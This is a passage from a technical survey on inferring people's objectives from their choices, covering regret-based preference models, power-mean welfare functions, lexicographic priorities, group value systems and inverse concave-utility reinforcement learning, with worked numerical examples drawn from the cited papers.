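where $Q^*$ and $V^*$ assume optimal behaviour from then on. Knox and colleagues found that regret described human choices better than the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within the clip. Their experiments used simple grid worlds.

If judges really do think this way, a common approach to learning rewards can fail in new environments. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that many methods assume that partial return explains human choices. Such a method may learn how good each action is in the training environment and treat this as the reward. These values can be wrong in a new environment where different actions lead to the exit.

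Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that the regret model assumes the judge understands the environment. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right. The person therefore prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. If a learning agent has a correct model of the grid, which doesn't wrap around, and assumes the person has the same model, it infers a large reward on the left.

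Marklund and Van Roy instead use the bootstrapped return, $\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$, where $V(s_T)$ is the judge's estimate of what will follow the clip. The mistake about the grid then affects $V$ but not $r$. They assume that an additive reward expresses the judge's preferences over infinite futures, that the judge compares clips by imagining how each would continue, and that the starting point of the imagined future has no effect on how often each state occurs in the long run. Under these assumptions, they prove that some pair $(r, V)$ fits all the judge's choices between clips, and that in every such pair $r$ expresses the judge's true preferences over infinite futures.

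The three scores can disagree when clips start in different places. In clip 1, the robot starts three steps from the exit, takes a step away and comes back. In clip 2, it starts ten steps away and takes two steps towards the exit. If the judge understands the maze, the scores are:

| Score | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Preferred clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | Neither |
| Cumulative advantage | −2 | 0 | Clip 2 |
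| Bootstrapped return | −5 | −10 | Clip 1 |

If both clips start in the same state and actions have predictable results, cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return always agree for such a judge, because they differ only by $V^*(s_0)$, the value of the starting state. Varying the starting state also helps to separate goals from beliefs. When every clip starts in the same state, one can add any amount $\phi(s)$ to the value of each state and adjust the rewards to compensate without changing any predicted choice.

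None of these scores can explain the 90 per cent answers if the judges know that the problem ends after round two and see only the round number, because nothing follows the second item and the cumulative advantage is still a sum of numbers that depend only on the state and the action. But suppose the judges expect four more items after the clip and care only about the total number of items people receive, with each item worth 1. They also expect that someone who gets neither of the first two items will complain and may end the sharing early. If they think AA and BB will each reduce the number of later items by 2.2 on average, 90 per cent of them will choose AB over AA, and 90 per cent will choose BA over BB.

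Judges who want equal shares give the same answers, and a model with one memory feature fits both groups equally well. An agent that learns to value equal shares will keep dividing things evenly even where nobody can complain, which only those judges want.

To distinguish them, an interviewer can tell the judges that the next four items will go to A, B, A and B whatever happens, and then repeat both questions. Judges who want equal shares should still choose AB and BA about 90 per cent of the time, while those who were worried about complaints should now be indifferent. If the proportion falls to 70 per cent, the remaining preference is $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, and expectations about the future account for the other 1.35.

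## Inferring how a decision maker trades off people's interests

People who want both A and B to get something can still make very different trade-offs between them. If B has less, one decision maker would give up a large benefit to A for a small one to B. Another would give up a benefit to A only if B gained about as much. If a learning agent knows how much each outcome is worth to each person, only the welfare function remains unknown, and the agent can infer where someone falls between these two.

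### One number for the concern with equality

The power means are a family of welfare functions that differ in a single number, the exponent $p$. For $n$ people with positive utilities $u_1, \dots, u_n$,

$$M_p(u) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^p\right)^{1/p} \;\text{ for } p \neq 0, \qquad M_0(u) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} u_i\right)^{1/n}.$$

At $p = 1$ the score is the average, which ranks outcomes the same way as the sum. At $p = 0$ it ranks them the same way as the product, which economists call Nash welfare. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, the score approaches the minimum. Exponents above 1 reward inequality, and at plus infinity only the best-off person counts. *Optimal Voting* (2026) calls this rule maximax and includes it mainly to complete the family.

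A lower exponent means more concern for whoever has less, as the scores of the unequal pair (9, 1) show:

| Exponent $p$ | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | −1 | −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of (9, 1) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1.8 | 1 |

An equal pair such as (4, 4) scores 4 at every exponent. Someone who prefers (4, 4) to (9, 1) therefore has an exponent below 1/2. If they also prefer (9, 1) to (3, 3), their exponent is above 0. These two answers rule out the sum, the product and the minimum.

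Comparisons between two unequal outcomes can be harder to interpret. For example, with three people, the outcome (12, 3, 3) has a higher sum than (8, 7, 2) (18 to 17) and a higher minimum (3 to 2), but a lower product (108 to 112). A preference for the first outcome is therefore consistent with two separate ranges of exponents, those above about 0.32 and those below about −0.64.

In the two-round problem, AA gives B nothing, so its score is 0 at every exponent of 0 or below. To tell these exponents apart, the questions must include options that give everybody something.

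### Learning the exponent from past decisions

Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, ask whether one could recover a policy maker's welfare function from past decisions, such as closing schools and restaurants during the Covid pandemic. They allow some people to count more than others, using weights $w_i$ that add up to 1:

$$M(u; w, p) = \left(\sum_i w_i u_i^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

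They chose this family because it follows from a set of axioms. One axiom is that measuring everyone's utility in larger or smaller units must not change the ranking.

The agent learns from data in which the policy maker either gives each outcome a numerical welfare score or only says which of two outcomes is better. In both cases the agent knows everyone's utilities, which are positive and lie within a fixed range, and the examples are independent draws from one distribution.

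One of their models of error makes close comparisons less reliable. The probability of preferring $u$ to $v$ is

$$P(u \succ v) = \frac{M(u)^\tau}{M(u)^\tau + M(v)^\tau},$$

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with $M^\tau$ as the strength. A larger $\tau$ means more consistent answers. At $p = 1/4$, the pair (9, 1) scores about 3.48, so with $\tau = 10$ the policy maker prefers (4, 4) to it 80 per cent of the time.

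Their main results concern how the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows with the number of people, $d$:

| Data | Known weights | Unknown weights |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare scores | No growth | $d \log d$ |
| Comparisons without errors | $\log d$ | $d \log d$ |
| Comparisons with a fraction $\rho$ of answers reversed at random | $\log d/(1-2\rho)^2$ | $d \log d/(1-2\rho)^2$ |
| Comparisons with more errors in close cases | No growth | $d \log d$ |

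The last row measures accuracy by log loss, while the two rows above it use the share of wrong predictions, so comparing them doesn't show that errors make learning easier. Weights account for most of the data needed, because each person adds another number to estimate. Random errors increase the data needed slowly at first and then steeply. A 10 per cent error rate requires about 1.6 times as much data as perfect answers, and a 40 per cent error rate requires 25 times as much.

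These results are more useful for understanding why the problem is hard than for planning a study. With 18 people, known weights and no errors, the formula requires about 4 million comparisons to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that the fitted exponent's rate of wrong predictions is at most 10 percentage points above the best exponent's. The guarantee covers every possible distribution of examples, so real problems may need far fewer comparisons. It also applies only to predictions, and two quite different exponents can make nearly the same predictions.

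The experiments illustrate this last point. Pardeshi and colleagues took their utilities from an earlier project with a US food-donation service. That project estimated how much each of 18 people, including donors, volunteers and staff, valued sending a donation to each of hundreds of organisations. Pardeshi and colleagues then simulated the policy maker by picking an exponent and weights themselves. To recover the exponent and weights, they tried a grid of exponents and fitted the weights for each by gradient descent.

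With welfare scores and a true exponent of 2.72, the estimates approached the true values as the data grew and the noise fell. With comparisons and a true exponent of −1.62, the fitted model predicted about as well as the true one given many examples, but the estimated exponent varied much more. The estimate was more stable in a further test with an exponent of 1.62. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that changing a negative exponent affects the fit less. For instance, (9, 1) scores 1.15 at $p = -5$ and 1.07 at $p = -10$. This is a drawback because people who care strongly about the worse-off have negative exponents, whereas 1.62 and 2.72 describe people who like inequality.

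### When benefits add up over time

The same fitting method works on comparisons of whole trajectories, with each person's return in place of their utility. But the learning agent also has to know at what point the decision maker applies the welfare function.

Suppose one plan gives A and B utilities of (9, 1) in round one and (1, 9) in round two, and another gives them (4, 4) twice. A decision maker with an exponent below 1/2 who scores each round separately and adds up the scores prefers the second plan. One who adds up each person's utilities first compares (10, 10) with (8, 8) and prefers the first plan, whatever their exponent. (If chance affects the returns, the agent must also know whether the goal is ex ante or ex post.)

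The inferred exponent also depends on when the learning agent starts counting benefits. If both people already had 10 before the first question, a choice between (4, 4) and (9, 1) is a choice between totals of (14, 14) and (19, 11). Someone who maximises the product picks (19, 11), because 209 is more than 196. A learning agent that ignores the earlier benefits interprets this as a preference for (9, 1) over (4, 4) and infers an exponent above 1/2, although the true exponent is 0.

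Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, investigated what people actually do. They recruited participants in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each participant saw 20 tables showing how much two hotel guests would enjoy each of four drinks, and chose one drink to serve to both. One of the tables contained these utilities:

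| Drink | Less happy guest | Happier guest | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | Most equal utilities |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | Largest minimum (maximin) |
| 3 | 4 | 11 | Largest sum |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | Largest single utility (maximax) |

To infer the rules behind the choices, the researchers scored each drink on each rule and divided each score by the best one in the table. They then fitted a weight for each of the four rules, with no weight negative and all four adding up to 1. They assumed that the probability of choosing a drink was proportional to $\exp(\theta \cdot F)$, where $\theta$ lists the weights and $F$ lists the drink's four scores.

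In the basic version, maximin had the largest weight for 83 per cent of the 36 participants. The figure was 63 to 83 per cent when a robot did the serving, whether the guests were friends, strangers or unspecified. But it was only 48 per cent among 33 people who imagined being one of the guests without knowing which. These participants talked less about fairness, and some of them treated the choice as a gamble or played safe. The learning agent may therefore be measuring different things when it asks "What should happen to these two people?" and "What would you want if you might be either of them?"

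The product selects drink 3, like the sum, but a power mean ranks drink 2 above drink 3 at any exponent below about −0.48. Gates and colleagues considered no rule between the sum and the minimum except mixtures of their rules, so some of the people they describe as following maximin may just have used a power mean with a moderately negative exponent.

In a second experiment, 24 people served two drinks from each table and 21 others served three. The researchers analysed each drink separately, and then treated all the drinks as one choice by adding up each guest's enjoyment. The table shows the percentage of people for whom maximin had the largest weight.

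| Drinks served | First drink | Second drink | Third drink | All drinks added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 58 | 46 | – | 87 |
| Three | 62 | 38 | 48 | 71 |

This suggests that people protect whichever guest has the smaller total, and will accept an unequal drink now if another can make up for it. The comparison isn't exact, since adding up two or three drinks raises the number of options from 4 to 10 or 20. But in 12 of the 20 tables, the choice of second drink in the two-drink version also differed significantly from the choice in the basic version, though the researchers didn't correct for running many tests. When they showed the totals directly to 60 new participants, maximin was again the best description of how most participants chose.

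The experiment provides little evidence about how long people keep such totals in mind. Participants could see all the drinks for a table on one page and change their earlier answers, so they could plan everything at once.

### Priorities and near-ties

Some decision makers refuse to trade one concern for another. A hospital might always treat the sickest patient first and consider other factors only to break ties. Taken literally, such a lexicographic goal is rather implausible, because two patients are almost never equally sick, so the other factors would almost never matter.

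Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, therefore let small differences count as ties. Each reward $r_i$ has a tolerance $\varepsilon_i$ and a consistency $\alpha_i$. The probability that $x$ is significantly better than $y$ on reward $i$ is

$$P(x \succ_i y) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\alpha_i\,(r_i(x) - r_i(y) - \varepsilon_i)\right)},$$

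and swapping $x$ and $y$ gives the probability that it is significantly worse. Whatever probability is left over is the probability of a tie, $P(x \equiv_i y)$. The decision maker goes down the list until some reward settles the matter:

$$P(x \succ y) = \sum_i P(x \succ_i y) \prod_{j<i} P(x \equiv_j y).$$

Suppose there are two rewards, each with a tolerance of 1 and a consistency of 3. If $x$ is better by 0.2 on the first and $y$ is better by 2 on the second, the first counts as a tie 89 per cent of the time, and the decision maker chooses $y$ about 87 per cent of the time. If $x$'s lead on the first reward grows to 2, they choose $x$ 95 per cent of the time. Fitting the rewards and tolerances by gradient descent also reveals the order of priority.

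Tolerances can produce cycles of preference. For example, a doctor might choose among three patients by need, but decide by benefit when two patients' needs differ by less than 65 days. Say each patient's need is 40 days greater than the previous patient's, but each would benefit much less from treatment. The doctor prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because of benefit, but prefers the third to the first because their needs differ by 80 days. Hüyük and colleagues use a cycle like this to show that some of their models have no equivalent with a single reward.

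The method was tested on simulated cancer treatment, where the alternatives are whole courses of treatment. The top priority was to keep a patient's average white blood cell count at 5 or more, and the second was to shrink the tumour. After training on 1,000 simulated comparisons, the lexicographic model correctly predicted 92.4 per cent of new ones, compared with 89.1 per cent for a model with a single reward. Policies trained on the lexicographic rewards beat the simulated clinicians' own policy in 71.5 per cent of comparisons, compared with 65.7 per cent for policies trained on the single reward. The improvement is modest, and the results of direct comparisons between the two kinds of policy varied widely across the five runs.

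The second application used real data on liver transplants in the United States, with 4,070 patients and 3,942 organs. Each transplant counted as a preference for the recipient over everyone else waiting. For every possible match, the researchers estimated how long the patient would survive without a transplant, which measures need, and how many extra days the organ would give them, which measures benefit. Under a single reward, a day of need was worth about 1.6 days of benefit, however much the patients differed. In the lexicographic model, need came first, and once the difference in need exceeded about 65 days, practically no difference in benefit could outweigh it.

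Hüyük and colleagues point out that this matches the system, which offers each liver according to how sick patients are, after which doctors can decline it to wait for one that would help their patient more. The inferred priority may therefore describe the order in which two groups of people make decisions, even if nobody involved believes that need should come first.

### Groups with different priorities

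People may also agree about what counts as safe or efficient but disagree about which matters more. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, separate these judgments by asking people both which of two trajectories is better on a single value, such as efficiency, and which of the two they prefer overall.

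Answers about single values train a vector of Markov rewards, one for each value, that everybody shares. The overall answers then determine how many groups there are, who belongs to which, and the weights $W_l$ that group $l$ gives to the values. A group's reward is the weighted sum

$$R_l(s,a) = \sum_i W_{l,i}\, R_{v_i}(s,a),$$

and the method also learns a policy for each group. This requires people to agree closely on what each value means. It also makes every group's objective additive, so a group that wanted to maximise the minimum of several values would not fit.

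Three measures describe the quality of the result. Coherence is the average share of people's answers about single values that the common rewards reproduce. Representativeness is the average share of people's overall answers that their group's weights reproduce. Conciseness is the share of trajectory pairs on which the two most similar groups disagree. The method looks for groups that make $(1 - \text{representativeness})/\text{conciseness}$ small. If two groups reproduce 95 per cent of overall answers and disagree on 20 per cent of pairs, the ratio is 0.25. Splitting one of them might raise representativeness to 96 per cent, but if the new groups disagree on only 4 per cent of pairs, the ratio rises to 1, so the method would keep two groups.

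Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues evaluate the method in two synthetic decision processes. The method can reproduce people's answers without finding the right groups. Suppose one group gives the first of two values a weight of 0.6 and another gives it 0.7. They disagree only about pairs in which one trajectory has more of the first value and, for each extra unit, between 1.5 and 2.3 fewer units of the second. If the data contain no such pairs, a single group reproduces every answer, and a policy trained for that group may displease one of the real ones. A better test is to fix each simulated person's group in advance and count how many people the method assigns correctly.

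The weights are also easy to misread, because their meaning depends on the units used to measure each value. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) describe a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. A city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the motorway, so the driver takes the motorway, although it is less efficient. If we measured efficiency in units half as large, the same weights would give −9.2 for the city route and −9.6 for the motorway, and the driver would take the city route.

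### Why did A get more?

Unequal treatment is the most common source of confusion in this kind of inference. Suppose a decision maker can split four items between A and B, and gives three to A and one to B. A learning agent could explain this in at least three ways.

- **B's interests count for less.** With an exponent of 1/2, equal benefits per item and no earlier allocations, this is the best division if A has about 1.7 times B's weight.
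- **B benefits less.** With an exponent of 1/2 and equal weights, it is also the best division if an item is worth 3 to A and 1 to B.
- **B had more before.** If B already had two items and A had none, this division leaves both with three.

The first decision maker is biased towards A, the second is trying to do the most good, with some concern for equality, and the third is correcting an imbalance. An agent that learns a low weight for B from the third will keep giving less to B long after A has caught up.

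The interviewer can separate these explanations by telling the decision maker that each item is worth the same to both people, or that neither has received anything before.

| Reason for favouring A | After learning that the benefits are equal | After learning that nobody has received anything |
|---|---|---|
| B's interests count for less | Still favours A | Still favours A |
| B benefits less | Divides equally | Still favours A |
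| B had more before | Still favours A | Divides equally |

If several reasons apply at once, the interviewer has to make both changes together. If the decision maker still prefers A, that points to unequal weights. All this depends on the decision maker believing the interviewer.

When only past decisions are available, the learning agent needs separate data on what people had already received and how much they stood to gain. The transplant study estimated benefit separately. The decision maker's own estimates would be best, because someone who wrongly thinks B gains little from treatment may neglect B without giving B's interests a low weight.

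A person who benefits less from each item can also get an equal or larger share. If an item is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, an exponent of 1/2 gives A three of the four items, for utilities of (9, 1). The product gives each person two, for (6, 2), and the minimum gives A one and B three, for (3, 3). If the agent knows the benefits and the history, and can assume equal weights, it can infer the exponent from the division.

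### If utilities cannot be compared between people

So far, a utility of 4 for A has meant as much as a utility of 4 for B. But nobody can look inside two heads and check. Even choices between lotteries leave the unit and zero point of each person's utilities open. Changing these for B alone can reverse the welfare ranking of (9, 1) and (4, 4):

| B's scale | Options | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
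| Original | (9, 1) or (4, 4) | 10 or 8 | 9 or 16 | 1 or 4 |
| B's utilities times 4 | (9, 4) or (4, 16) | 13 or 20 | 36 or 64 | 4 or 4 |
| B's utilities plus 10 | (9, 11) or (4, 14) | 20 or 18 | 99 or 56 | 9 or 4 |

The sum depends on B's unit but not on B's zero point. The product doesn't depend on the unit, but it needs a meaningful zero, such as the outcome if the two people fail to agree. The minimum needs both a common unit and a common zero, because it depends on who is worse off. In the weighted power mean, multiplying B's utilities by $k$ changes the ranking in the same way as multiplying B's weight by $k^p$, so without a common unit we cannot tell from the data whether B counts for less or just has utilities on a smaller scale.

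One solution is to apply the welfare function to something countable, such as items, doses or days of survival. The agent can then learn how the decision maker divides these things, but the exponent no longer measures only how much the decision maker cares about equality. Someone who adds up people's happiness, and thinks each person's happiness grows with the square root of the number of items they get, ranks every division the same way as a power mean with $p = 1/2$. The two interpretations lead to different divisions if the agent starts dividing something else, such as money for people with very different needs.

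Another approach is to use only each person's ranking of the options. Reward learning may already do something like this when it pools many people's comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that fitting one reward to such data, if a solution exists, ranks the options by their Borda count. This voting rule gives an option one point each time a person ranks it above another option.

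The Borda count needs no common scale, but it ignores how much anyone gains or loses, and it depends on which options are included. Suppose three people rank X above Y above Z, and two rank Y above Z above X. X gets 6 points, Y gets 7 and Z gets 2, so Y wins. If we remove Z, which nobody ranks first, X beats Y by 3 points to 2.

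## Inferring an objective over how often things happen

The learning agent often has only a record of how frequently the decision maker did each thing. Suppose the decision maker gave person A two thirds of the items, in no particular order. Under an additive objective, this split can only reflect indifference or repeated mistakes. But if each additional item is worth a little less to the same person, two thirds can be the best share.

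### Concave functions of the occupancy measure

Concave-utility reinforcement learning, or CURL, replaces expected return with a concave function $F$ of the occupancy measure:

$$\max_{\pi} F(d^\pi).$$

An objective is concave if a mixture of two occupancy measures scores at least as high as the same mixture of their scores. Roughly, the more often something already happens, the less a further increase is worth. Some researchers minimise a convex function instead and call the field convex reinforcement learning. *On the Global Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) instead uses the name "RL with general utilities", because the objective may not be convex.

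The framework covers several seemingly unrelated problems. In the table, $\langle r, d\rangle$ is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by its share of time. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero when they are the same.

| Goal | Function to maximise |
|---|---|
| Ordinary expected return | $\langle r, d\rangle$ |
| Exploring evenly | $-\sum d \log d$, the entropy of $d$ |
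| Copying an expert | $-\lVert d - d_E\rVert^2$ |
| Earning reward while staying close to old data or habits | $\langle r, d\rangle - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(d \,\Vert\, d_0)$ |
| Earning reward under a limit on expected cost | $\langle r, d\rangle$, among policies within the limit |

*Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) also lists attitudes to risk, such as wanting a high return with a low variance. These don't quite fit, because two lotteries can differ in variance but have the same occupancy measure. A's total varies if a coin toss decides between AA and BB but not if it decides between AB and BA, yet any function of the occupancy measure gives both lotteries the same value.

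Zahavy and colleagues prove that for some concave objectives, no Markov reward has exactly the same optimal policies. This is because every Markov reward has a deterministic optimal policy, while a policy that maximises entropy may have to be random. A reward can still make the right policy one of many optimal policies, so standard inverse reinforcement learning can infer a reward that makes wrong policies optimal too.

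### An objective that looks like indifference

Take a problem with one state, in which the decision maker repeatedly gives an item to A or B and wants to maximise

$$F(d) = 2\log d(A) + \log d(B), \qquad d(A) + d(B) = 1.$$

The gradient of $F$ gives the rate at which $F$ increases with each share, which is $2/d(A)$ for A and $1/d(B)$ for B. These rates must be equal at the best division, so $d(A) = 2/3$.

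| A's share | Value of slightly more for A | Value of slightly more for B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 67% | 3 | 3 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 5 |

A standard method observing the decision maker assumes an additive reward and optimal choices. Under those assumptions, A would get every item if giving one to A had the higher reward, and likewise for B. Since both get items, the rewards must be equal. Kim and colleagues describe the feasible set as a cone of rewards attached to the observed occupancy measure. The cone is wide at a corner of the polytope, but here the observed point lies between two corners, and the cone contains only constant rewards. They fix the scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, which leaves only a reward of one half for each action.

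Equal rewards are the only explanation left, so the usual problem of having too many explanations is gone, but this one is wrong. Equal rewards make every policy optimal, so an agent that breaks ties in A's favour will give A everything, which scores minus infinity on the true objective.

Allowing for mistakes doesn't help. With $\beta = 1$, the Boltzmann model fits A's two-thirds share by making the reward for giving an item to A $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ higher than the reward for giving it to B, and it treats every item given to B as a mistake. An agent that maximises this reward also gives everything to A.

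### From one decision maker to a crowd

The gradient is still useful if one treats it as a reward that changes with behaviour. The tangent to a concave function never lies below it, so for any two occupancy measures,

$$F(d) \le F(d^*) + \langle \nabla F(d^*),\, d - d^*\rangle.$$

If no achievable $d$ earns more than $d^*$ under the reward $\nabla F(d^*)$, the last term is never positive, so $d^*$ maximises $F$. Conversely, if some achievable $d$ earns more, a small step from $d^*$ towards $d$ increases $F$. A policy that produces $d^*$ is therefore optimal for $F$ exactly when it is optimal for the reward $\nabla F(d^*)$.

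Geist, Perolat and colleagues (2022), in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning*, interpret this as a mean-field game, a model of a vast population of identical agents, each too small to affect the whole. For example, thousands of clerks might hand out items, each receiving a reward of $2/d(A)$ for giving an item to A and $1/d(B)$ for giving one to B, where $d$ now gives the shares across the whole crowd. If half the items go to A, the reward is 4 for serving A and only 2 for serving B, so clerks switch to A. When A's share reaches two thirds, both rewards are 3 and no clerk gains by switching. This is a mean-field Nash equilibrium, and for any concave $F$ the equilibria are the same as the optimal policies.

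The clerks are only a mathematical device. A real decision maker's choices change the shares, but ignoring this effect is harmless because a small change at the optimum brings no first-order gain.

Exploitability measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. If $R(s,a,d)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ when the crowd behaves according to $d$, then

$$\phi(\pi) = \max_{d} \sum_{s,a} \big[d(s,a) - d^\pi(s,a)\big]\, R(s,a,d^\pi).$$

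Exploitability is what one clerk could gain by switching to the best policy while everyone else carries on. In the example the average clerk always earns 3, so the exploitability is $4 - 3 = 1$ when A's share is a half, 0 when it is two thirds, and $5 - 3 = 2$ when it is 80 per cent. By the tangent inequality, $F$ is below its maximum by at most the exploitability. When A's share is a half, $F$ is only 0.17 below.

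### The ship's captain

Çelikok and colleagues use this equivalence to infer an objective from behaviour. They begin with a case in which the standard feasible set excludes the true reward. A captain sails across a grid towards one of three ports. The reward is 10 at port A, 5 at B and 1 at C, -100 for entering shark-infested water, and 0 on every other square. The ship always goes where the captain steers it, so the best plan is a direct route to A.

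But the captain is under heavy mental strain and knows that mistakes are likely. So they head for B by a route that leaves room for error, wandering somewhat but taking special care to avoid C. Çelikok and colleagues model this with the fourth goal in the table of objectives. The distribution $d_0$ describes a policy that takes little mental effort, and the objective penalizes the captain for departing from it.

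Under the true port rewards, the direct route to A is the only optimal policy. The captain doesn't follow it, so no set of rewards that make the captain's policy optimal can include the true ones. This remains the case however many voyages the learning agent observes. Every reward in the standard set rates these voyages at least as highly as the direct route, so an agent that never makes steering mistakes would have no reason to prefer A. (Çelikok and colleagues don't calculate the captain's policy from a particular effort cost, but the argument requires only that the captain avoids the direct route.)

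### A feasible set based on exploitability

Their alternative is to look for rewards of the form $R(s,a,d)$, which may depend on the occupancy measure, and to keep every reward that puts the observed policy $\pi_E$ in equilibrium:

$$\mathcal{R} = \{R : \phi(\pi_E; R) = 0\}.$$

To check a candidate, the learning agent fixes $d$ at the observed occupancy measure $d_E$, which turns $R$ into an ordinary Markov reward. It then solves the resulting decision process and subtracts the observed policy's return from the optimal return. The candidate is feasible if the difference is zero.

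Since $d$ can take infinitely many values, no table could list all the rewards, and the agent must choose a family of functions with parameters $\theta$. For example, it might assume that the decision maker maximises $w\log d(A) + (1-w)\log d(B)$ for some unknown weight $w$. At the observed shares of two thirds and one third, the rewards are $1.5w$ and $3(1-w)$, and the observed policy earns an average of 1. The exploitability is

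$$\phi(w) = \max\big(1.5w,\; 3(1-w)\big) - 1.$$

This equals 0.5 at $w = 0.5$ and 0.2 at $w = 0.8$, and is zero only at $w = 2/3$. Within this family, the agent correctly infers that A has twice B's weight.

Finding a feasible reward can itself be written as a game:

$$\min_{\theta}\, \max_{d} \sum_{s,a} \big[d(s,a) - d_E(s,a)\big]\, R(s,a,d_E;\theta).$$

One player looks for the departure from the observed behaviour with the largest gain, and the other adjusts the parameters to reduce that gain. The second player raises $w$ from 0.5, where the best departure gives everything to B, and lowers it from 0.8, where the best departure gives everything to A.

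Çelikok and colleagues borrow an algorithm for this game from Goktas and colleagues. It finds a reward with exploitability at most $\epsilon$ in a number of iterations of order $1/\epsilon^2$, so reducing the error to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many iterations. The bound applies if the parameters form a closed, bounded, convex set, the exploitability is convex in them, and the rewards vary smoothly. The convexity condition holds for a weighted sum of known functions, as in the example, but usually fails for a neural network. The bound limits only computing time, not how many demonstrations the agent needs.

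### What zero exploitability leaves open

A constant reward passes the test for any behaviour, because no clerk can gain by switching if every choice gives the same reward. Passing therefore shows only that an objective is consistent with the behaviour, which is much weaker than identifying the true objective.

The test also evaluates $R$ only at the observed occupancy measure, where $R$ is an ordinary reward and the condition is the same as the standard one, except at states that the decision maker never reaches. So inverse reinforcement learning gave the correct marginal value of 3 for both items. The mistake was to assume that they would still be worth 3 if A's share changed. The new feasible set allows the value to change but doesn't determine how, and the agent learns this only from the family it assumed at the start.

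The set, as Çelikok and colleagues define it, includes rewards that aren't gradients of a concave function. Suppose an item for A gives a reward of $d(A)$ and an item for B gives a reward of $2d(B)$. At the observed shares both rewards are 2/3, so the exploitability is zero. But these rewards are the gradient of $\tfrac12 d(A)^2 + d(B)^2$, and a two-thirds share for A gives this function its lowest possible value, so the decision maker would be doing as badly as possible. To exclude such cases, the agent must consider only rewards that are gradients of concave functions.

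Restricting the family in this way still leaves many candidates. The logarithms could be replaced with powers:

$$F(d) = \frac{w\, d(A)^p + (1-w)\, d(B)^p}{p}, \qquad p < 1,\; p \ne 0.$$

For each exponent, including 0 for the logarithmic objective, some weight makes two thirds the best share for A. To see how these objectives differ, suppose half of the items sent to A now get lost on the way, and the decision maker cares about the items that arrive.

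| Exponent $p$ | A's weight that explains the original behaviour | Share of items sent to A after the losses begin |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.59 | 50% |
| 0 | 0.67 | 67% |
| −1 | 0.80 | 74% |

One decision maker sends less to A because deliveries there now achieve less, another sends the same amount, and a third sends more to make up for the losses. Observing a decision maker in both situations would therefore reveal the exponent as well as the weight.

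If that isn't possible, the agent needs a rule for choosing among the candidates. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose one for additive rewards in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. They take a bounded part of the feasible set and use the "average" of the policies it recommends for the new setting. They show that the agent can find this policy by planning with the centre of that part. This gives no guidance in the two-thirds example, because all the additive candidates are constant and so is their average.

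The captain's rewards are harder still to recover, because the gradient combines the value of the ports with the cost of mental effort. A version with one state shows the difficulty. If a decision maker gives A two thirds of the items and pays a cost for departing from habit, the implied difference in reward is

$$r(A) - r(B) = \lambda\left[\ln\frac{2/3}{d_0(A)} - \ln\frac{1/3}{d_0(B)}\right].$$

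If the habit is to give A half the items, the difference is about 0.69 when $\lambda = 1$ and 2.08 when $\lambda = 3$. If the habit is to give A two thirds, the difference is zero. The agent must therefore know both the habit and the penalty for breaking it to work out how much the decision maker values each outcome. The same record may instead reflect a liking for variety or limited attention, which would need separate tests.

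### Working from a finite record

Çelikok and colleagues assume that the learning agent knows the transition function, and they report no experiments. In practice the agent must also estimate the decision maker's behaviour from a limited number of observations. For each state-action pair, Çelikok and colleagues propose using the share of observations in which the pair occurs, or one divided by the number of pairs if it never occurs. As printed, the formula gives shares that add up to more than 1 whenever a pair is missing, so anyone who uses it has to rescale them.

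More seriously, a small error in the estimated behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred set of rewards. If A's true share is two thirds, there is a 30 per cent chance that A gets all of the first three items. An agent that treats this record as the true behaviour will accept any additive reward that ranks A at least as high as B, whereas the true shares allow only equal rewards. Even with a long record, the agent will accept only equal rewards if it estimates A's share at 99.9 per cent, but the larger set if it estimates 100 per cent. Çelikok and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee for finite samples, and expect one to be difficult to prove without further assumptions.

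Later work helps only indirectly. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) considers games in which the method uses samples of behaviour instead of the exact policies. The method penalises both exploitability and the distance between simulated and real observations. This problem is generally neither convex nor concave, so the method is guaranteed to approach only a stationary point, where small changes bring no improvement but a better solution may exist elsewhere.

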